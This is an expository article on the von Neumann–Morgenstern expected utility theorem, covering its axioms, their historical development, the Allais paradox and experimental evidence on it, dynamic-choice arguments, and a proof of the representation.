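# Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and its extension to preferences over actions and their effects

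## Lotteries, preferences and what the theorem says

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. It concerns prospects whose results depend partly on chance. If an agent's ranking of these prospects satisfies four conditions, called completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, then we can assign a number to each possible result so that the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when its probability-weighted average is higher. The numbers are the agent's utilities, and the average is the prospect's expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in the 1940s.

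### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern illustrated their method with a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The definitions below use the same example.

An outcome is what finally happens, as far as the agent cares about it. Here the outcomes are tea, coffee and milk. If the agent also cares whether the tea is hot, hot tea and cold tea are separate outcomes. A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to 1. A coin toss that brings tea on heads and milk on tails is a lottery, and so is coffee for certain, which gives coffee probability 1. In a lottery p, outcome o has probability p(o). The outcomes in a lottery are mutually exclusive. Someone who accepts the toss gets tea or milk but never both, so it does not matter that milk goes well in tea.

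Two lotteries can be combined into a third. The mixture αp + (1−α)q gives lottery p with probability α and lottery q otherwise. If p is a fair coin toss between tea and milk, q is coffee for certain, and α is 0.4, the person gets tea with probability 0.2, milk with probability 0.2 and coffee with probability 0.6.

The preference relation, ≽, is the agent's ranking of lotteries. We write p ≽ q when the agent considers p at least as good as q, and p ~ q when the agent considers them equally good. Besides ranking the three drinks, the relation includes the comparisons between lotteries that the theorem depends on, such as whether the person would rather have coffee for certain or the toss, and whether they would still choose coffee if the coin gave tea nine times in ten.

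### The dispute over numerical utility

In 1657, long before utility entered the study of chance, Christiaan Huygens valued a gamble at its average payment. In his game, one player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player picks a hand. Huygens valued the second player's position at five shillings. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023) traces how a coin game that Gabriel Cramer described in 1728 created a problem for this rule. The game pays one coin if tails first comes up on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible stopping point adds one half to the average payment, so the average is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay an unlimited sum to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of money instead of the money itself, with utility equal to the logarithm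 of a person's wealth.

Economists took up expected utility in the 1870s, and most accepted it, with reservations, until the 1910s. By the early 1940s, Moscati reports, it had few supporters left. This was because ordinalists, among them the economist Vilfredo Pareto, held that choices reveal the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, two sets of numbers from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* fit that order equally well: 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for milk, or 100, 0 and −8.

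Expected utilities, however, depend on which set one uses. On the first set, the toss between tea and milk has an expected utility of 2, the same as coffee. On the second, the toss has 46 and coffee has 0. On a third set, 3, 2.5 and 1, which keeps the same order, coffee has the higher expected utility. If all three sets describe the person equally well, the person can't use expected utility to choose between the toss and coffee.

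In the standard account, which Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* summarises, economists treated utility as measurable from about 1870 to 1910 and then retreated to mere order. Pareto began this retreat around 1900, and John Hicks completed it with *Value and Capital* in 1939. Moscati, in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, argues that "cardinal" utility, which measures more than order, arose during the retreat. It grew out of a discussion Pareto had started about whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another.

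Pareto had noticed that utility can be measured numerically if a person can judge one improvement to be exactly as large as another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted the mathematics but rejected this premise, because they doubted that any reproducible observation corresponds to such a judgement. They wanted to ask people only which of two things they prefer. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of an agent's utilities, and enough to justify averaging them. Von Neumann later had the same idea and gave it a simpler form.

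If the tea drinker chooses coffee for certain over the toss between tea and milk, any utilities that reproduce this choice by averaging must put coffee above the midpoint between tea and milk. The step from milk to coffee must therefore be larger than the step from coffee to tea. This rules out both of the textbook's sets of numbers, but not 3, 2.5 and 1. Choices involving tosses with other probabilities narrow the possible utilities further, until only the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely.

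Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves raised the objection that they had assumed what they set out to prove, namely that one preference can exceed another in size. They answered that they had assumed only that people can combine imagined events with probabilities and rank the results. They also argued that if a person cannot compare some prospects, neither numerical utilities nor the indifference curves of ordinalist economics (lines joining bundles of goods that the person finds equally good) exist. If the person can compare all of them, numerical utilities follow and the curves are unnecessary.

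The dilemma works only if the comparisons extend to lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument for that extension is weaker than they suggest. They thought the extension was safe because anyone who can imagine two situations can also imagine having each with a given probability, and anyone whose livelihood depends on chance, such as a farmer, has to compare such prospects anyway. But someone can imagine a prospect without having a preference about it. An ordinalist can therefore rank drinks without having any preference about coin tosses that decide which drink they get.

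It is also unclear what the resulting numbers measure. The person may have refused the toss because tea is only slightly better than coffee, or because gambling over drinks is unpleasant, and the choice alone does not show which. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), note that several authors have debated whether these utilities measure the strength of preference that economists had long been looking for or are a new kind of utility, but they leave the question open.

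### The theorem

In modern form the theorem has two parts. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The preference relation ≽ satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, an assignment of a number u(o) to each outcome o, such that for all lotteries p and q

p ≽ q if and only if Σp(o)u(o) ≥ Σq(o)u(o),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. That is the existence part. The uniqueness part is that another function v reproduces the same ranking in this way exactly when v = αu + β for some numbers α > 0 and β. (Here α is any positive number and need not be a probability.)

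Utility therefore has an interval scale, on which only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Everyday temperature scales are also interval scales. Ten, twenty and thirty degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Twenty is twice ten, but 68 is not twice 50, so it is meaningless to call one day twice as warm as another. It is meaningful to say that the two steps between these temperatures are equal, because they are equal on both scales. Suppose likewise that the tea drinker's utilities are 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for milk. The step from milk to coffee is one and a half times the step from coffee to tea, and this ratio is a fact about the person, although the value of 1 for tea is a convention.

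An interval scale is enough for choosing between lotteries. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, replacing u by αu + β, with α > 0, turns every expected utility E into αE + β, so the lotteries stay in the same order. Other transformations of u can change that order. Squaring the three utilities above gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which preserves the order of the drinks, but the toss, with an expected utility of 0.5, now ranks above coffee, which it did not before.

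The tea drinker's preferences come first, and the utilities summarise them. The tea drinker need not consult utilities or average them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". So the theorem alone does not establish that a rational person maximises expected utility. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the argument for that conclusion needs two further premises, that rational preferences obey the axioms and that the function u is the agent's true utility function.

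The theorem describes one person's utilities and provides no way to compare them with anyone else's. It also takes the probabilities as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted these as frequencies in long runs of trials, so that an agent's opinions about likelihood would not affect the measurement of that agent's desires.

The 1944 edition of the book contained the axioms without the proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern explain in the preface to the second edition (1947) that they had promised to publish the proof in a periodical but found it more convenient to add it to that edition as an appendix. Their list of axioms also differs from the modern one. Fishburn and Wakker found no explicit statement of independence in any edition up to the third (1953). Roughly, independence requires that if two lotteries are equally good, replacing one with the other inside a larger lottery makes the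 larger lottery neither better nor worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built this in without stating it, because they mixed classes of equally good lotteries rather than single lotteries. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit versions in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the resulting confusion in 1952.

### From outcomes to causes and effects

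The theorem doesn't depend on what the outcomes are, but once the agent has described them, each outcome has a single utility, however it came about. Suppose the tea drinker is in an office kitchen and can either take the last bag from the shared tin or wait for a colleague who may be making a pot. Both actions can end with the same cup of tea, but a considerate person may still care a good deal about which one led to it. An action–outcome pair (a, o) records both the outcome o and the action a that brought it about.

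Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered one version of this worry, that a person might enjoy or dread taking a chance, apart from its outcome. They replied that under their axioms nobody can formulate such a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction, and that doing better would require a more refined psychology than economics then had. Their reply covers only gambling. Whether the method can accommodate an agent who cares about causes more generally depends on what "preferences over cause–effect pairs" means, and the phrase has at least three readings.

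One can treat the pair of an action and its outcome as the prize, so that "tea, by taking the last bag" and "tea, by waiting" are different prizes. Lotteries are then defined over these pairs, and a utility function u(a, o) assigns each pair a value. The axioms apply unchanged, but they cover every lottery over pairs, including one in which a coin flip decides whether the person takes the last bag or waits. The approach therefore depends on whether an agent has, or could have, preferences about lotteries in which chance selects the agent's own action.

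Alternatively, the agent ranks outcomes on the supposition that they perform a given action. For example, they might compare tea with milk supposing that they take the last bag, and again supposing that they wait. Rankings of this kind, with the action held fixed, are within-action preferences. Each yields a utility function with its own zero and unit, and no conversion between these scales is known. This leaves open how to rank a lottery reached by one action against a lottery reached by another, and what exactly it means to suppose that one acts.

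The remaining reading keeps the utilities of outcomes unchanged, and the cause only fixes the probabilities of its effects. If waiting brings tea with probability 0.7 and milk with probability 0.3, then with the utilities above waiting has an expected utility of 0.7, slightly more than the 0.6 of coffee for certain. The original theorem needs no change, but the agent has to know whether the 0.7 should be the frequency with which tea follows waiting or the chance that waiting would bring the tea about. These may differ. If people tend to wait when they have already heard the kettle, tea follows waiting more often than waiting produces tea.

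## The axioms and what each one rules out

The four axioms constrain the preference relation ≽ over all lotteries built from a fixed set of outcomes. Completeness and transitivity apply to rankings of any kind, so ordinal utility theory needs them even when chance is not involved. Continuity and independence concern mixtures of lotteries, and adding them to the first two allows the ranking to be represented by numerical expected utilities. Below, p ≻ q means that the agent strictly prefers p to q, so p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not.

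### Completeness

*For all lotteries p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.*

Offered any two lotteries, a complete agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. The agent never finds them impossible to compare.

Completeness requires a person either to prefer one of any two options or to count them as equally good. Career choices are a familiar counterexample. Suppose a graduate can train as a surgeon or join an orchestra, and after much thought she prefers neither. The hospital then adds £100 a year to the surgeon's salary. She prefers the better-paid surgical post to the original one, so if she had counted the original as exactly as good as the orchestra, she would now prefer surgery. She still has no preference between surgery and the orchestra, so she did not count the original two options as equally good.

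She still has to choose, and the gap in her preferences can lose her money. Suppose she holds the better-paid surgical post. She doesn't prefer it to the orchestra, so she may swap. She doesn't prefer the orchestra to the original surgical post, which pays £100 a year less, so she may swap again. She is then £100 a year worse off, though neither swap went against her preferences. This cannot happen to someone with complete and transitive preferences who never accepts anything worse than what they hold.

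But the graduate may either swap or refuse. If she remembers what she has given up and refuses anything worse than that, she keeps both the £100 and the gap. Her choices then depend on her history and the offers in front of her, which doesn't seem irrational.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts of their own here. They thought it might be more realistic to allow that people cannot compare some things, and they expected a theory without completeness to give each prospect several numbers instead of one. They considered this less satisfactory and did not develop it. The mathematician Robert Aumann did so in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He dropped completeness, kept versions of the other axioms, and still obtained a utility function u for which

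if p ≻ q, then p has the higher expected utility, and if p ~ q, their expected utilities are equal.

The converse does not hold. If p has the higher expected utility, the agent may prefer p or may be unable to compare the two. Very different utility functions can also fit the same preferences. If the graduate's only strict preference among the three posts is for the extra £100, we can assign 1 to the original surgical post, 1.01 to the better-paid one, and any number at all to the orchestra. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that, under a suitable continuity condition, a set of utility functions recovers the information that a single function loses. In their representation, p is at least as good as q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility.

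Preferences over action–outcome pairs can also be incomplete. The person in the office kitchen may have complete preferences within each action, yet no view on how getting tea by taking the last bag compares with getting milk by waiting.

### Transitivity

*For all lotteries p, q and r, if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.*

Sensible rules can violate transitivity. Suppose an office worker judges drinks by flavour, price and nutrition. From best to worst, the worker ranks them tea, coffee, milk on flavour; coffee, milk, tea on price; and milk, tea, coffee on nutrition. The worker prefers whichever of two drinks does better on two of the three counts, and so prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. No utilities can represent these preferences, because tea's utility would have to be higher than itself.

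The standard argument against such a cycle is the money pump. Suppose the worker has a glass of milk and is offered coffee in exchange for the milk and a penny. The worker prefers coffee by more than a penny's worth, and accepts. The worker then trades the coffee and a penny for tea, and the tea and a penny for milk, ending up with the same glass of milk and three pence poorer.

A worker who foresees the whole series of offers can avoid being exploited if the seller leaves after one refusal. The worker knows that if they take the tea, they will accept the last offer and end up with milk. They prefer coffee to milk, so they buy the coffee, refuse the tea and go home with the coffee, a penny poorer.

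The escape fails against a more persistent seller, described by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in 2000. This seller makes three offers whether or not the worker accepts the earlier ones, each time offering the drink that the worker prefers to the one in hand. The worker will accept the last offer because no others follow. At the second offer, a worker holding coffee can accept and finish with milk, or refuse and finish with tea. The worker prefers milk to tea, and so accepts. Accepting the first offer also leads to milk and refusing it leads to tea, so the worker accepts that one too. Even with foresight, the worker ends up with the original drink and is again three pence poorer.

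When all three drinks are on the table at once, the worker will prefer another drink to whichever one they pick. A defender of cyclic preferences can answer the seller example by saying that the worker should resolve at the start to keep the milk, or that few people ever meet such a seller, but neither reply solves this problem. The worker could choose by some separate rule, but then their preferences between pairs would no longer guide the choice, and it is unclear why anybody should want to measure them.

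Transitivity can also fail when options differ only slightly. A person may be indifferent between a cup of tea and the same cup with one more grain of sugar, at every step from no grains to a thousand, and still much prefer the unsweetened cup to the last one. This person's indifference is not transitive, even though their strict preferences never form a cycle.

### Continuity

*If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are probabilities α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, such that αp + (1−α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.*

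When p is preferred to q and q to r, continuity requires that a gamble between p and r be better than q if the chance of r is small enough, and worse than q if the chance of p is small enough. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.

Someone who puts life before money absolutely compares two lotteries by the probability of survival, and looks at the money only if those probabilities are equal. Let p be living with an extra £100, q living without it, and r dying. This person prefers p to q and q to r. But any mixture αp + (1 − α)r with α below 1 carries some risk of death and q carries none, so no such mixture is better than q. Expected utility with real-number utilities cannot represent these preferences. If death has utility 0, life 1, and life with the extra £100 1.001, then risking death for the £100 maximises expected utility whenever the risk is below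 1 in 1,001. Replacing 1.001 with a number closer to 1 lowers this threshold, but it stays above zero as long as the extra £100 adds any utility.

Everyday behaviour supports continuity. People cross busy roads to save a little money, and most don't think this is a mistake. Someone who gave life absolute priority would almost never let money influence a decision, because two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of death.

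This shows that absolute priority is unusual and demanding, but not that it is incoherent. The person's ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence if they break ties by average money. No seller can lead them through a cycle of trades that leaves them worse off. They can still compare averages if they use two numbers, one for survival and one for money, instead of a single utility. Absolute priority therefore seems to show a limit on what one number can measure, rather than a failure of reason.

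### Independence

*For all lotteries p, q and r and every α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r.*

Under the independence axiom, if two mixtures contain the same component with the same probability, that component should make no difference to which mixture is better. Suppose the tea drinker prefers coffee for certain to a fair toss between tea and milk. Mixing each option half and half with milk produces one mixture that gives coffee or milk with equal chances, and another that gives tea with probability 0.25 and milk with probability 0.75. Independence requires the tea drinker to prefer the first mixture.

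The axiom also has versions for strict preference alone and for indifference alone. Fishburn and Wakker note that all the versions are equivalent under suitable ordering and continuity conditions.

The main argument for independence is that the results of a lottery are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but nobody receives two results of the same lottery, so it seems that one result cannot make another more or less valuable. The economist Paul Samuelson had doubts about independence until 1950, when he accepted it after, by his own account, much brooding over the "magic words" *mutually exclusive*.

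The statistician Leonard Savage gave the same idea a different form, the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. More generally, when two gambles have the same outcome in some circumstances, the choice between them should depend only on the circumstances in which their outcomes differ.

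Savage and Milton Friedman claimed in 1948 that the theorem needs only a condition weaker than independence, namely that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both of them or worse than both. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Samuelson persuaded Savage in 1950 that the theorem needs independence in full. Savage in turn persuaded Samuelson that independence was a reasonable demand. He first used an argument about bets, which Samuelson later found less convincing than the argument from mutual exclusion.

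### What the 1944 axioms left unsaid

Von Neumann and Morgenstern sorted their axioms into three groups. Independence is not one of the axioms. Group 3:A requires preference to be a complete and transitive ordering. Group 3:B requires that when one thing is preferred to another, a mixture of the two ranks between them, and it also requires continuity. Group 3:C gives rules for calculating with mixtures.

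The missing axiom is implicit in what the letters u and v stand for. They denote "utilities", which in 1944 meant whole classes of equally good lotteries, not numbers or single lotteries. Suppose p and p′ are equally good, so both belong to the same class u. Mixing u with another class v can have only one result, so mixing p with a lottery from v must be as good as mixing p′ with it in the same proportions, which is what independence asserts about indifference.

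Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing indifference classes to adding masses in physics. Adding masses makes sense only because replacing a body with another of equal mass never changes the total, which physicists know from experience. Nobody had shown that replacing an outcome in a lottery with an equally preferred one leaves the lottery equally preferred. The mathematician Norman Dalkey pointed out this gap in 1949, but hardly anyone noticed. Malinvaud's 1952 note was the first published work to explain it.

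Modern presentations state independence openly, but they have a hidden assumption of their own. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule 3:C:b reads

α(βu + (1−β)v) + (1−α)v = γu + (1−γ)v, where γ = αβ.

On the left, the agent has a probability α of reaching a second lottery, which then gives u with probability β. On the right, a single draw gives u with probability αβ. The rule that treats these as the same is usually called the reduction of compound lotteries. The modern version does not state this rule as an axiom because it defines a lottery as only a list of outcomes and their probabilities, so a two-stage gamble and a one-stage gamble with the same list are the same lottery. We made this assumption in the previous section when we turned a 0.4 chance of a fair toss between tea and milk into a 0.2 chance of each.

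Reduction is harmless if the agent cares only about the final outcome. Someone who enjoys suspense, or dislikes waiting through two draws, has a reason to distinguish the two gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw this, and wrote that of all their axioms, reduction comes closest to excluding pleasure in gambling itself.

### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known objection to independence at a conference on risk in Paris in 1952. He used francs, but the usual version is in dollars and has two questions. The first offers a choice between

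- A: 1 million for certain, and
- B: 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

The second offers a choice between

- C: 1 million with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89, and
- D: 5 million with probability 0.10, and nothing with probability 0.90.

Many people choose A to avoid any risk of missing a fortune, and D because five times the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning.

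No utility function can produce both preferences. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of 5 million, 1 million and nothing. If the agent prefers A to B, then

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(1) from both sides:

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Add 0.89u(0) to both sides:

0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0).

The left side is now the expected utility of C, and the right side is the expected utility of D. So anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, whatever their utilities are.

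The contradiction also follows from independence directly, without any numbers for utility. Let s be a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. All four options are mixtures in which the agent gets either 1 million or s with probability 0.11, and something else with probability 0.89:

- A = 0.11(1 million) + 0.89(1 million)
- B = 0.11(s) + 0.89(1 million)
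- C = 0.11(1 million) + 0.89(nothing)
- D = 0.11(s) + 0.89(nothing)

By independence, the agent prefers A to B exactly when they prefer 1 million to s, and prefers C to D under the same condition.

Savage had Allais's preferences himself at first. He changed his mind after picturing the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
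| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

The table makes it look arbitrary to choose differently in the two questions, because the last column is the same for both options in each question and the other two columns don't change between questions. But as Fishburn and Wakker observe, the table adds tickets to a problem that Allais specified only in probabilities. The winning tickets for C could be different from those for D. Lining them up is legitimate only for an agent who regards any two gambles with the same probabilities as equally good.

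Allais rejected the argument from mutual exclusion because he thought possible results can affect each other's value even though only one of them will happen. In the first question, a 1 in 100 chance of winning nothing removes the certainty of a prize. In the second, the agent will probably win nothing anyway, so Allais thought an additional 1 in 100 chance of nothing had little effect.

### How often people choose this way

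Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". The results vary enormously, and the experiments they collected also differ in design. John Conlisk (1989) gave students the original questions with imaginary millions, a version in which the gambles were played out in stages, and a pilot version with small real payments. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) tested a representative sample of the Dutch population as well as students in a laboratory. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016) used top prizes of between $23 and $35 and split the probability of the risky part almost evenly between the best and worst outcomes, where Allais had split it ten to one.

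| Experiment | People | Top prize (2010 dollars) | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, original questions | 236 | 8.8 million, imaginary | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, in stages | 212 | 8.8 million, imaginary | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, pilot | 49 | 44, real | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 401 | 5.7 million, imaginary | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 524 | 28, real | 18.5% | 7.1% |
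| Huck and Müller, students | 74 | 28, real | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, one of four versions | 155 | 23, real | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Across all the experiments with imaginary prizes, Blavatskyy and colleagues found that about three times as many people chose A and D as chose B and C. With real prizes, B and C was slightly more common. But the real prizes were nearly always small, because experimenters rarely pay out large sums, and among the experiments with real money a larger prize made Allais's pattern more likely. These results therefore don't show that people would obey independence if the millions were real. When Conlisk presented the shared 0.89 chance as a separate stage, Allais's pattern largely disappeared, although the overall probabilities were the same. This suggests that the pattern partly reflects a failure of reduction rather than independence.

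The word "fragile" fits the direction of the effect better than it fits the case against independence, because choosing B and C violates the axiom just as choosing A and D does. In the last row of the table, most people violated it by choosing B and C, whereas Allais expected A and D.

*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the variation to the probabilities that experimenters chose. In the 34 earlier experiments that used Allais's own probabilities, the share of people choosing A and D was 17.4 percentage points higher than the share choosing B and C. In the other 47, it was about 3 points lower than the share choosing B and C.

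They then ran an online experiment with 2,102 people and a much wider range of probabilities. They asked people to name the prize that would make two options equally good, rather than relying only on choices. For example, people said how large a prize H would have to be for a lottery with a 9% chance of H, a 90% chance of $27 and a 1% chance of nothing to be as good as $27 for certain. They also said how large H would have to be for a 9% chance of H to be as good as a 10% chance of $27. Anyone who maximises expected utility gives the same answer to both questions. When the risky part paid H nine times in ten, as in this example, people on average asked for a somewhat larger H if they were giving up certainty, as Allais would have expected. When it paid H only three times in ten, they asked for a smaller H if they were giving up certainty.

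Even a clear majority for A and D may not reflect a stable preference, because people make mistakes. This difficulty is greatest in a related problem from Allais, the common ratio problem. In its usual form, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence requires the same choice in both.

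Suppose someone's preferences satisfy independence and slightly favor the $3,000 option in both pairs, but they make random errors of about the same size each time. The difference in expected utility is only a quarter as large in the second pair, so errors reverse the choice more often there. If the person picks the $3,000 option 80% of the time in the first pair, normally distributed errors would reduce this to about 58% in the second. Even though their underlying preferences satisfy independence, they would then show Allais's pattern about 34% of the time and the reverse pattern only 12% of the time.

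In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) used stated values to avoid this problem in an experiment with 900 people. They found no systematic preference of the kind Allais described. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) object that stated values can mislead too. They also argue that adding a random error to each lottery's expected utility is a strange way to model someone who obeys independence, because the resulting preferences almost always violate it. If the errors affect the utilities of the prizes instead, the bias in ordinary choices disappears.

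They propose a stricter test that works under either model. It counts a violation only when most choices favour the certain $3,000 in the first pair and most favour the $4,000 gamble in the second. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% show a violation by this test and 7% show the reverse pattern. In the 2024 data, each pattern appears about 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid agree that the choice of probabilities matters a lot.

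In the 89% problem, errors of this simple kind should not favour either pattern, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both questions. However, McGranaghan and colleagues found that errors had more influence on the question involving certainty. On present evidence, many people violate independence near the probabilities Allais chose, but his pattern is not a general law of how people treat risk.

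### Choosing in stages

How often people violate independence does not establish whether violating it is irrational. Mongin (2019) argues that Allais cared about the question of rationality. His paradox was part of a normative argument about what reasonable people may prefer, and decision theorists generally did not treat it as an empirical refutation of expected utility theory until the late 1970s. Defending independence as a requirement of reason means showing that violating it is a mistake, usually by spreading the choice over time.

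Suppose an agent prefers A to B and D to C, and the 0.89 part of the lottery is resolved first. If it doesn't happen, the agent has either 1 million or the gamble s, and may then pay a small fee to swap one for the other.

Suppose the agent would then prefer 1 million to s, and that they start with C. They prefer D, so they pay a small fee to exchange C for D. If the 0.11 part comes up, they hold s and pay another small fee to exchange it for 1 million. They end up with what C would have given them, minus two fees. If the 0.11 part doesn't come up, they get nothing, as they would have with C, and have lost one fee.

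Suppose instead that the agent would prefer s to 1 million, and that they start with B. They pay to exchange it for A, and if the 0.11 part comes up, they pay again to exchange 1 million for s. They end up with what B would have given them, minus the fees. Being indifferent between 1 million and s doesn't protect them, because adding a penny to one side breaks the tie. So whatever the agent would prefer at the later stage, one of Allais's two preferences leads them to pay fees without gaining anything.

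As with the money pump, the agent can avoid a loss by looking ahead. If they know that they will exchange s for 1 million later, they have no reason to pay for D now, so they keep C and lose nothing. But they still prefer D, and they can't get it unless something prevents them from changing their mind. Wakker, in *Nonexpected Utility*, compares choosing before one learns how the first stage turned out with choosing afterwards. Our agent would rather choose before, and might pay to avoid learning the result until the choice is fixed. Refusing free information looks odd in a rational agent, though less so if we compare it to leaving one's credit cards at home because one knows what one will want in the shop.

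Several critics have instead rejected a premise of the argument. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra allow the agent to plan one thing and later want another, provided its plans take this into account. Uzi Segal gives up reduction, so the agent need not be indifferent between a two-stage lottery and the one-stage lottery that gives each outcome the same overall probability. Edward McClennen's agent carries out its plan because it adopted that plan earlier.

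Mark Machina's 1989 objection seems the most serious. The argument assumes that once the 0.89 part has failed to happen, the agent should compare 1 million with s as though that part had never been possible. This is close to assuming independence, which also requires the agent to ignore the part that the options share. Machina denies that risks already run must be irrelevant. Someone who has just escaped an 89% chance of nothing may reasonably feel differently about s from someone who has just missed an 89% chance of a million. A defender of independence can answer that the agent should describe these as different outcomes, but that makes the way an outcome came about part of the outcome.

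## How the utility numbers are constructed

If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, we can construct their utility function, whether or not reason requires those axioms. An outcome's utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise.

Suppose a colleague of the tea drinker also ranks tea first, coffee second and milk last. We offer the colleague a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives either tea or milk. When the gamble gives tea nine times in ten, the colleague takes the gamble, and when it gives tea half the time, the colleague takes the coffee. We vary the probability of tea between these values until the colleague finds the two options equally good, which happens at 70%. If tea has utility 1 and milk 0, coffee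 has utility 0.7.

The colleague now has to choose between a 60% chance of coffee and a 50% chance of tea, with milk as the alternative in both. Coffee is as good as a 70% chance of tea, so the first gamble is as good as a 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 chance of tea. That is less than 0.5, so the colleague prefers the second gamble. Given the axioms, we can work this out from the 70% figure alone, without asking the colleague to compare the two gambles. The colleague would prefer the first gamble if the chance of coffee were above 5/7, or about 71%.

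### The proof

The general proof works the same way for any finite number of outcomes. Completeness lets us compare every pair of outcomes, and transitivity rules out circular preferences, so there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. (If several outcomes tie for best or worst, we pick one.) If b and w are equally good, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes and, by independence, between all lotteries, so giving every outcome the same number represents the preferences. Now suppose b ≻ w, and write L(x) for the lottery that gives b with probability x and w otherwise, so that L(1) is b for certain and L(0) is w for certain.

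We first need to know that a higher chance of b is always better, so that L(x) ≻ L(y) whenever x > y. Start with y = 0. The lottery L(x) is a mixture of b and w, and w for certain is the same mixture with w in the place of b. Since b ≻ w, independence gives L(x) ≻ w. If y is above 0, we can write the two lotteries as

L(x) = (y/x)L(x) + (1 − y/x)L(x)

L(y) = (y/x)L(x) + (1 − y/x)w.

They differ only in the second component, and L(x) ≻ w, as just shown, so independence gives L(x) ≻ L(y). For the colleague, a 42% chance of tea amounts to an 84% chance of playing the 50% gamble and a 16% chance of getting milk straight away, which is worse than playing the 50% gamble for certain.

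Next, we find a chance x for each outcome o such that o ~ L(x). If o is as good as b, the chance is 1, and if it is as good as w, the chance is 0. Otherwise b ≻ o ≻ w. Call a chance x high if L(x) ≻ o and low if o ≻ L(x). Because a higher chance of b is always better, every high chance lies above every low one. Let x* be the boundary, the largest number that no high chance falls below. We can show that o ~ L(x*) by ruling out both L(x*) ≻ o and o ≻ L(x*).

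- If L(x*) were better than o, then L(x*) ≻ o ≻ w. By continuity, we could mix a little of w into L(x*) and still have something better than o. But this mixture gives b a chance below x*, so there would be a high chance below the boundary.
- If L(x*) were worse than o, then b ≻ o ≻ L(x*). By continuity, we could mix a little of b into L(x*) and still have something worse than o. There would then be a low chance above the boundary, and every high chance would have to lie above that, so x* would not be the largest number that no high chance falls below.

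Completeness leaves only o ~ L(x*). Any other chance of b gives a lottery strictly better or worse than L(x*), so x* is unique and we can define u(o) = x*. This step fails for the person who puts life absolutely before money, because no gamble between the best outcome and death is exactly as good as living without the extra £100.

Now take any lottery p. By independence, we can replace an outcome o in it with the equally good lottery L(u(o)), and the result is as good as p. We do this for one outcome after another, and by transitivity the final result is still as good as p. It is a two-stage gamble that can end only in b or w. The first stage selects an outcome o with probability p(o), and the second gives b with probability u(o). Reduction, which the definition of a lottery already contains, turns this into a single chance of b:

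E(p) = Σp(o)u(o).

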